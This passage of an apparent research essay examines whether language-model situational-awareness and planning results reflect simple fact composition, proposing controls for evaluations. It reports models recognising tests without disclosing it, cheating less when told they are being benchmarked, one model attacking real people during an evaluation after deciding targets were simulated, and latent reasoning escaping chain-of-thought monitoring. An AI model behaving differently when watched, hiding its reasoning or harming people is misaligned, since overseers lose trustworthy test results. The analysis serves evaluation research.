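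Berglund and colleagues worry that a model could pass a safety test by using information from a paper about the test. They ruled out chain-of-thought reasoning because human overseers could read it and step in. They also warn that even scores close to 100% on their one-hop and two-hop tests would not show that a model has a dangerous form of situational awareness.

Most of the prompts describe Pangolin in the third person, as in "Pangolin is given the input", so the model doesn't have to believe that it is Pangolin. The experiment is therefore a useful template for a control. If a later model could act on descriptions of an invented chatbot as well as it acts on facts about itself, that ability would be enough to explain its success with facts about itself.

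### The Situational Awareness Dataset

In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which tests models on questions about themselves. It has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes tasks in which models state facts about themselves, recognise text they wrote, identify the context they are deployed in and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge. *AI Awareness* (2025) reports that even a top model, Claude 3 Opus, scored only about two-thirds of the maximum. That model dates from early 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

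The tasks differ greatly in what they require. The questions in this table are illustrations and don't come from the dataset:

| Kind of task | Illustration | What a right answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic identity | What is your name? | A stored fact, or a line in the system prompt |
| Technical details | Which API endpoint do developers use to reach you? | A stored fact, or a hop from the model's name to public documentation |
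| Instructions that depend on identity | If you are an AI, answer in German. If you are a person, answer in English. | A stored fact and a rule from the prompt |
| Test or deployment | Does this text come from a test or from a real user? | Knowledge of what tests look like |
| Own writing | Which of these two paragraphs did you write? | A comparison with what the model itself would write |

A model can answer questions about its basic identity by recalling a stored sentence, and the same can be true of reports of learned traits. Composition matters most for questions about technical details. A model that knows it is GPT-4o can recall GPT-4o's endpoint just as it would recall any other model's. The instruction task also needs only one fact about the model, that it is an AI, which nearly every chatbot has learned in training to say.

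A model's ability to recognise its own writing is harder to reduce to stored facts. *Know Thyself?* (2025) treats this ability as more than a claim of identity, because the model has to pick out its own output, and finds that earlier studies of self-recognition disagree. A model might recognise its writing by self-simulation, computing how it would have continued the text and checking whether the words match. But it could also use a public description of its style. If many web pages complain that a certain model overuses a certain word, that model can find its own paragraph by looking for the word, and so can any other model trained on those pages.

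A total score therefore needs a breakdown by task. Take a test with equal numbers of the five kinds of question in the table, each with two options. A model that gets the top three kinds right and guesses on the other two would score

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 80%.

It would look fairly aware of its situation, although it couldn't recognise a test or its own writing at all.

### The same task without the self

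SAD's instruction task is useful for studying composition because the model shows its conclusion by how it responds, which leaves it no chance to reason in writing first. *Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) keeps this feature but removes the need for self-knowledge. The model must answer an unrelated question, such as one about photosynthesis, in a language that depends on a small problem, so the first word of the response reveals what the model decided. For example, it should use German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and English if it is less.

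The test had 250 items in each of eight areas, including arithmetic, cause and effect, and other people's beliefs. Each item appeared twice, with its two conditions in a different order each time, for a total of 4,000. The right response was always in a language other than English, so the model also had to avoid answering in the language of the prompt. The 18 models tested had no built-in written reasoning and were limited to ten tokens per response. GPT-4.5 did best with about 75%, followed by Grok-2 with 67% and Llama 3.1 405B with 66%. GPT-4o mini scored 40% and Llama 4 Scout 12%.

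These scores help interpret SAD because a model that can work out which condition holds but still answers in English by default will also fail SAD's instruction task, even if it stores the fact that it is an AI. Hagendorff and Fabi's arithmetic items aren't an exact control, since they require two sums and a comparison, while the SAD task requires one stored fact. An item such as "If Paris is in France, answer in German" would be a closer control.

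The benchmark has a weakness that the paper partly acknowledges. English is never the right choice, so a model could score 100% by always switching languages. As a check, the paper tests models on 800 items for which English is correct. The models averaged 86.5%, and the paper concludes that shortcuts were unlikely to be a major factor. But a model that always answers in English would score 100% on these reversed items, so a high score on them is informative only in combination with the original score.

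The two scores can be combined. Suppose a model solves a share c of the items in both versions, and on the rest it answers in English with probability e and in the other language with probability 1 − e. Its original score M and its reversed score R are then

M = c + (1 − c)(1 − e)

R = c + (1 − c)e.

Adding them removes e and gives c = M + R − 1. A model that scores 65% on the original items and 87% on the reversed ones solves about 52% of the items. A model that always answers in English scores 0% and 100%, so c is correctly zero. The calculation assumes that the model solves both versions equally often, but it estimates hidden reasoning better than either score alone.

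Another experiment made the arithmetic progressively harder. GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4% and lost only 5.9% as the numbers grew. GPT-4o mini, which had done poorly on the main benchmark, averaged 85.8% and lost 9.9%, which led Hagendorff and Fabi to suspect a shortcut. Every item told the model to answer in English if a sum had a certain value and otherwise in another language. Because the stated value was always wrong, a model could get every item right simply by following the instruction after "otherwise", without computing the sum.

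### Swapping identities

An evaluator can find out how a model answers questions about its situation by changing whom the questions are about. For example, the evaluator could ask a Claude model "Who heads the company that trained you?" and then ask the same question about a different model. Such controls are simple enough to add to most tests.

The simplest change is to replace "you" with a name. Asking Claude about GPT-4o gives a hop-matched control. Asking Claude about "Claude" is just as useful, because it requires the same facts as the original question but doesn't require the model to know that it is Claude. A model that answers correctly about "Claude" but wrongly about "you" resembles the amnesiac Brad Pitt in Berglund and colleagues' example, who knows facts about Brad Pitt without knowing that they apply to him.

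A model may do better on questions about its own developer simply because its training contains more text about that developer, or because the developer is more famous. Testing two models on each other's facts removes the second problem. Write AA for model A's score on questions about A, AB for its score on questions about B, and so on. The average advantage for a model's own facts is

((AA − BA) + (BB − AB)) / 2.

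Suppose model A gets 90% on questions about itself and 80% on questions about model B, while B gets 88% on questions about itself and 85% on questions about A. A leads by 5 points on the questions about A, and B leads by 8 points on the questions about B, so the average advantage is 6.5 points. Both models answer both sets, so a set that is easier for both doesn't affect the result. But if all the questions use names, this advantage reflects only greater familiarity. Evidence of self-knowledge has to come from comparing a model's results on questions that say "you" with its results on questions that use its own name.

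Another control is to give the model a different identity in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. An evaluator could tell the Claude model that it is GPT-4o, made by OpenAI, and ask the same question. Even without this control, the evaluator should remove any real system prompt that states the model's name, because the model can read the first hop from it.

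The evaluator can also change a public fact. The prompt might state that Maria Lindqvist, an invented person, took over as head of Anthropic last week. Asked "Who heads the company that made you?", a model that first identifies Anthropic and then its head should name Lindqvist, but one that memorised the whole answer as one sentence about itself may not. The evaluator also has to ask "Who heads Anthropic?" under the same prompt, since a model that disregards the announcement won't name Lindqvist in answer to either question.

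| Control | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Name of another model | Same score as for "you" | Composition can explain the score, apart from the step from "you" to the developer |
| The model's own name | Much higher score than for "you" | The model knows the facts but often fails to apply them to itself |
| The model's own name | Same score as for "you" | The model has linked "you" to its name, possibly through a stored sentence |
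| False identity in the system prompt | Answer follows the prompt | The model takes its identity from the text in front of it, or is playing a role |
| False identity in the system prompt | Answer stays the same | The model has an identity from training that the prompt doesn't override |
| Changed fact about the developer | Answers to both questions change | The model reaches the answer through its developer |
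| Changed fact about the developer | Only the answer about Anthropic changes | The model probably has a stored answer about itself |

The false identity is the hardest to interpret, because companies train models to adopt the roles assigned by system prompts. A follow-up question can help, such as "Leaving aside any role, which company trained the model that is writing this?" A model that answers "Sam Altman" to the original question and "Anthropic" to the follow-up has kept the assigned role separate from its own origin. Doing so takes a little more than repeating a label, though a model could also learn this distinction from fine-tuning examples.

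Berglund and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment comes close to two of these controls. Leaving out the Pangolin descriptions showed that the German reviews depended on them. The researchers also asked the trained models to reply as other chatbots. German became more common in those replies too, but the effect was at least ten times smaller than for Pangolin. The models had mostly associated the behaviour with Pangolin's name, and to some extent with unrelated names.

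These controls show where a model's answers come from, but not whether the model understands its situation. Once evaluators know the source of the answers, they can apply the procedure for estimating a composition-only score to the right hops. Doing so requires many questions about each developer, preferably on fixed facts such as the year and city the company was founded in.

### Recognising a test

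SAD also tests whether models can tell if a short text comes from an evaluation or from real use. This ability, called evaluation awareness, matters because test results are misleading if a model behaves well only during tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest.

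A model can recognise that a transcript looks like a test without any view of its own circumstances. It may notice the resemblance and then recall what is usually true of tests, for instance that someone will grade the answer. These are ordinary hops from a cue to a category to a fact about that category. A person who had never been tested could sort the same transcripts. If the model held a standing judgement about its own circumstances, that judgement should also persist when the wording changes and affect what the model does.

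Most benchmark questions have a recognisable format, such as a list of options, so a model can detect many tests by format alone. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates format from purpose by rewriting real users' requests as benchmark items and including test material that looks like casual conversation. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran 5,733 of these prompts on open models that they had also tested on ordinary transcripts. Scores were lower on these prompts than on the transcripts, falling from 0.64 to 0.49 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.68 to 0.51 for Gemma 2 9B. Both models recognised more than 90% of the test prompts in benchmark format, but only by detecting the format, since they also labelled nearly all the real requests in that format as tests.

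The best model still reached 0.62, so some models picked up on more than format. The two sets of prompts also differ in content, which could explain part of the drop. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may use better cues. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) found signs of this by asking six small models to explain their judgements. Models with under 5 billion parameters cited format or artificial-looking details in over 90% of their reasoning. At around 12 billion, this fell to about 60%, and the models more often recalled a specific benchmark or inferred the purpose of the question. Recalling a benchmark is the kind of composition Berglund and colleagues had in mind.

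A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognised the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could distinguish tests from real use using the internal activity of six open models, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of the difference. On individual prompts, the internal signal hardly predicted whether a model would mention being tested. In UK AI Security Institute tests summarised in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

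A model can also answer questions about its situation correctly but not act on those answers. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In those cases, the model would have passed a question-and-answer test of whether it knew its circumstances, even though it didn't act on that knowledge.

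### If situational awareness is just the use of facts

One can reply that composition is part of situational awareness, not a rival explanation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines situational awareness as a model's skill at identifying which of its general knowledge applies to itself and its context, and applying that knowledge when it chooses actions. The paper explicitly separates this from awareness in the philosophical sense. On this definition, a model that goes from "this is a benchmark" to "someone will check for cheating" and then behaves honestly is using situational awareness by joining facts.

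The practical concern doesn't depend on the mechanism either. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could cheat on a task. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Because the line stated the model's situation, the model didn't need to detect the evaluation. It only had to draw a conclusion from a stated fact and act on it, which is enough to make a safety test misleading. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose the one change to the prompt that had seemed most telling in earlier tests.

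Anthropic's measurements also suggest that models act on such conclusions. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this figure does not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

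If anything, latent composition makes the concern more serious. Overseers get a warning if a model has to write "this looks like a test, so I should be careful", but not if it can make the same connection in one forward pass. Showing that a high SAD score comes from composition therefore doesn't show that the model is safe to test.

The reply is convincing about the danger, but it doesn't show that the scores measure situational awareness. The 2022 definition requires the model to identify which knowledge is relevant to it, and a model asked a question like "Who heads the company that trained you?" doesn't have to do that. The paper describes reasoning about oneself in response to a prompt as only a step towards doing it unprompted. A model could answer every question in SAD and never use those answers while fixing a program or negotiating a contract.

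A more direct test would give the model an ordinary task in which some fact about its situation matters, and leave it to notice the connection. For example, the evaluator might include a note in one file of a programming task that graders inspect every solution produced on a named server, and include evidence in another file that the model is running on that server. The control would use the same files with a different server name in the second one. To check whether the model can make the connection, the evaluator could ask it what another AI agent on the named server should expect. If the model predicts inspection for the other agent but doesn't change its own behaviour, it can connect the facts but either hasn't applied them to itself or has no reason to act differently.

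## Tests of planning

Most planning tests give a model a goal and check whether its first move is right. Suppose someone asks a model which train to take first on a journey from Lisbon to Vienna. The model may recall the whole itinerary from a travel guide. If the prompt contains a timetable in which only one line runs into each station, the model can start at Vienna and repeatedly look up the previous station until it reaches Lisbon. Or it may consider several routes and pick one that works. All three methods lead to the same answer, but only the last is planning in the sense used here.

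A model plans if it compares alternatives before choosing, or if its representation of an outcome it hasn't reached yet determines an earlier choice among several options. Following a chain of lookups isn't planning by this definition, because the goal is only the starting point for the lookups and no step involves a choice. Recalling an itinerary from a travel guide isn't planning either, because the guide's writer made the choices.

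Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning that researchers can test on written text. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a certain word later (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write a context in which that word fits (backward planning). A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" before it writes "is". That doesn't meet the second condition, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. Latent composition can easily make an answer available early, so only the second condition separates planning from ordinary lookups.

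### The star graph

The star graph looks like a pure planning problem. The planning item with the map from S to G is a small example. One version in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* has five arms of four nodes each, all starting from a centre. The prompt lists the 20 links in random order and names the nodes with random numbers, so the model can't have memorised the answer. A model that picks one of the five first steps at random is right 20% of the time.

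Suppose the correct arm runs from the centre to 31, 12, 58 and finally 44, which is the goal. A model can find the first step as follows:

1. Which node leads to 44? 58.
2. Which node leads to 58? 12.
3. Which node leads to 12? 31.

Node 31 is next to the centre, so it is the answer, and the model can find it without checking the other four arms. A hop-matched control would use five chains of command with invented names and include the question of who manages the manager of Gail's manager. Greenblatt's tests with the facts in the prompt show that recent models can easily do three lookups of this kind.

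The most detailed results come from Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, who asked only for the first node and allowed no written reasoning. Converted to accuracy, their scores for five arms of four nodes were:

| Model | Asked directly | With solved examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 30% | 33% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 99% | Not available |

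Xu and colleagues argue that any score above chance "necessarily reflects multi-step latent planning". Such scores do show that the model takes several internal steps, but each step could be just a lookup. They exclude arms of two nodes because the model could return the node next to the goal, which they consider a shortcut. An arm of four nodes requires the same lookup three times, and it is hard to see why repeating the lookup would make it planning.

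Their evidence also suggests that models solve the task through lookups. In a small transformer they trained from scratch, attention concentrated on the links between the goal and the centre whenever the model solved graphs with three or more arms. They also tested fine-tuned language models on arms longer than those in training. Many wrong answers were nodes on the correct arm but too close to the goal, as if the model had started tracing back from the goal and stopped too early. For Qwen 2.5 7B, such answers made up 95% of errors.

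### Branching and chain length

If a model traces back from the goal, longer arms should make the task harder, while additional arms should matter little. Xu and colleagues varied the two separately. They applied the standard correction for guessing, so that a score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 scored as follows with solved examples in the prompt:

| Nodes per arm | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms |
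|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

Each score comes from only 100 graphs, so differences of about 0.1 may be chance. With up to five nodes per arm, going from two arms to ten made no clear difference, whereas longer arms lowered the score regardless of the number of arms. With six nodes per arm, having ten arms did lower the score, perhaps because the model had to find each link in a list of 60. These scores don't prove that GPT-5.4 traces back, because a model that moved outward along all the arms at once would also need more steps for longer arms but not for more arms.

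Other studies test fewer combinations of arm count and path length. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) used graphs with three or five arms and path lengths of three or five, in every combination. On the largest graphs, models trained only with ordinary next-token prediction failed, while a model also trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved every test graph.

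Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, kept the length of the arms fixed and varied their number from two to five. When the links were in random order, none of 11 training runs succeeded with any number of arms, even when the model only had to produce the first node. When the links of each arm stayed together and the question came before the graph, all 11 runs succeeded with every number of arms. The number of hops was the same in both cases, so a low score on a star graph can reflect the order of the list or the training method. A control must therefore present its facts in the same order as the planning item.

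The small transformer beat chance on arms of up to three nodes, fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen 3 32B on arms of up to five, and GPT-5.4 on arms of up to seven, which require six lookups. The fine-tuned models learned nothing when trained directly on arms of six or more nodes, but models trained on five-node arms could solve arms of up to eight. When trained to write out the path backwards, the small transformer solved 20-node arms after 20 training updates.

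Xu and colleagues say this ceiling supports monitoring written reasoning, since a model that needs many steps would have to write them down. They think the ceiling is unlikely to disappear suddenly in the strongest models. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has scored 100% on a lookup benchmark that includes chains of ten hops. If models solve star graphs by lookups, Astra's ceiling is probably well above seven.

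### Adding branches in both directions

Tracing back works because only one link leads into each node. An evaluator can prevent this by adding a second incoming link to every node after the first on each arm, from a side chain that doesn't start at the centre. The side chains should branch in the same way.

In the version with four nodes per arm, a model tracing back from the goal now finds two candidates at each of its three lookups. If it picks one blindly each time, it reaches the right first step with probability (1/2)³, or 12.5%. If it guesses among the five first steps whenever it ends up elsewhere, its expected score is

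0.125 + 0.875 × 0.20 = 0.30.

A model that follows a single chain of lookups would score 100% on the original graph and about 30% on this one. To do better, a model has to keep several candidates and check which one connects to the centre.

Branches away from the centre are also necessary, because otherwise the model could follow each of the five arms outward as a single chain. If every node has two onward links, three steps from the five possible first nodes lead to 5 × 2³ = 40 end points, only one of which is the goal. The evaluator must also ensure that exactly one first step leads to the goal and that the correct route doesn't stand out by its number of links. Because the branches make the list of links much longer, the evaluator should test the original star with the same number of extra, unconnected links to measure how much the longer list alone lowers the score.

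Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained models the size of GPT-3 Small to write a correct route through a graph. Each graph had two correct routes from start to goal and one decoy route, and the three shared no intermediate nodes. They compressed the models' hidden states into a limited set of codes and used these to estimate mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They tested whether a model that had just read the graph held more information about the correct route it was not going to write than about the decoy.

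On routes of four nodes, including the start and goal, a model with ordinary training held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy, and it solved 92% of the graphs. On routes of six nodes, the ratio was only 1.45 and the model solved 60% of the graphs. Training the model to predict several tokens at once raised the ratio to 1.82 and accuracy to 85% on the longer routes, but slightly lowered both on the shorter ones.

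This is evidence that models represent alternatives, but not that they compare them. Tracing back from the goal along both correct routes would leave the same information behind, even if the model never compared the routes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that mutual information isn't a direct measure of planning. A more direct test would be to make one route worse, for instance by adding a toll, and see whether the model switches to the other.

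They also measured how far ahead the models' early computation extends. On sentences from an invented grammar, the information about upcoming steps fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. On the path-finding task, it didn't fall steadily. For short routes, the hidden states held more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, even though the model had to write the first sooner. The researchers point out that this resembles working backwards from the goal, which is also what a chain of lookups would do.

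### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best evidence of planning comes from a task with many acceptable answers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. This suggests that it planned the rhyme in advance, rather than improvising the line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

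The researchers then changed these features, much as they had swapped Texas for California in the Dallas experiment. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to write a different line that led up to "habit". When they suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green" from another poem, the ending changed too, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem, injecting "green" changed the second line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

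The planned word also influenced the words before it. The features for "rabbit" helped activate features for comparisons, which raised the probability of "like" in the middle of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this part of the line as well.

A correct immediate answer is much weaker evidence of planning. The first step on a star graph is a single output, and a chain of lookups can produce it. In the poem, the model represented a word several tokens before it had to write it, when many other lines were possible. Changing the represented word also changed the words the model wrote leading up to it. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

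Composition may still explain how the model found the word. "Rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and is associated with carrots, so one or two lookups could have produced it. But the usual kind of composition doesn't explain why the model then wrote a line that leads to it.

The experiment also leaves open how the model chose between "rabbit" and "habit". Both were active, but this doesn't show that the model tried out a line for each and kept the better one. The injections show that the model can write towards a word once it has one, but they don't show how often it picks a word in advance without an injection. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model improvised the others or their method missed the features. The plan also covers only a single line of verse, which is very different from keeping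 a goal through hours of work.

### Computation that later words can use

Before the poetry experiment, researchers had often been able to predict a model's later words from its hidden states. This is weak evidence of planning because, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, anyone could predict the future output of a model that always writes the same word.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a model's computation at one token can help it predict later ones. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that is of no use for the next token because it will help with later tokens. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this also turns out to be useful later. For example, a model reading a story about a harbour may represent boats because the next word is probably about boats,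 and the same representation will help several sentences later.

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed how models learn. In ordinary training, an error on a later token also adjusts how the model processes earlier ones, which can teach it to prepare for later tokens. They blocked this influence to produce what they call a myopic model, in which the processing at each position is trained only to predict that position's output. If an ordinary model does much better than a myopic one, it must be pre-caching.

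They first built a task on which preparation clearly pays. The model reads random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and at each position n it must output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ,

where zₙ is randomly 0 or 1. The sine of the current number is useless for the current output, but up to ten later outputs may need it. The ordinary model computed each sine as soon as it read the number. When zₙ was 1 in 30% of cases, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

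Ordinary text gave a very different result. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that couldn't use any earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context without learning to prepare for later tokens. At this scale, most of what looks like thinking ahead is breadcrumbs. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in a family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, so pre-caching may matter much more in current models.

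*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the same interpretation for Gemma 2. The researchers trained a simple predictor to predict up to five tokens ahead from the model's hidden states. The predictor relied more on features the model had learned to help predict the next token than on features it had learned to help predict later ones.

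Even clear pre-caching isn't necessarily planning. The model that stored sines prepared for later outputs, but it had no goal and made no choices. In the poem, "rabbit" looks like pre-caching because it was probably of little use for choosing the first word, "His". It is also evidence of planning because it changed the words between "His" and "rabbit".

### Smaller models mostly don't write towards the rhyme

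Hanna and Ameisen tested models from the Qwen 3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if the word after it will be "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. When the researchers switched off that model's features representing the coming word, it did worse on these cases.

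This meets their definition of planning, but it is also a two-hop question, from the job description to "accountant" and from "accountant" to "an". It has the same structure as the question about the second letter of "Fuji", except that the model then writes the bridge entity. The model therefore makes this very short plan by composition, and a high score doesn't show that it can plan further ahead.

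To test planning in couplets, researchers collected 985 first lines on a range of topics and had the models write the second. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced its features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, it used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows that it was planning ahead.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the lines the model had written under this intervention and from its original lines. If the model had planned for the new rhyme, the altered lines should have been easier to finish with it than the original lines, but they were not. The models usually began the second line without preparing for the rhyme and retrieved the sound from earlier text only near the end, which is closer to a lookup than to planning. In a small minority of couplets, however, larger models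 seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

Other studies of open models give a similar picture:

- *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B solves the rhyming task by improvising. On programming problems, it switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next.
- *What's the plan?* (2026) used simpler interventions and could change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models.
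- *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the rhyme becomes readable at the line break as models grow, in all three families it tested. Whether the model actually uses that information there depends on the particular model.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to repeat the poetry result on small models. Jacopin tested four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. Interventions affected the rhyme only when made at the end of the prompt, right before the model had to write the rhyming word. When Jacopin injected a word at the line break and let the model compose the whole line, the line began with that word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same.

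These features might have been the wrong ones, because Jacopin found them by looking for features that directly promote a word, while Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from the finished line. Jacopin also replaced the entire hidden state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. In these models, the rhyme depends very little on the hidden state at the line break.

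Jacopin reads the result as limiting where the original finding applies, not refuting it. That is reasonable, since Hanna and Ameisen also find that backward planning develops later than forward planning as models grow. But all of these open models are far smaller than today's leading systems, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. To learn whether a current model plans, an evaluator would need its developer to run the same intervention, replacing the goal before the model starts and checking whether the intermediate steps change to suit the new goal.
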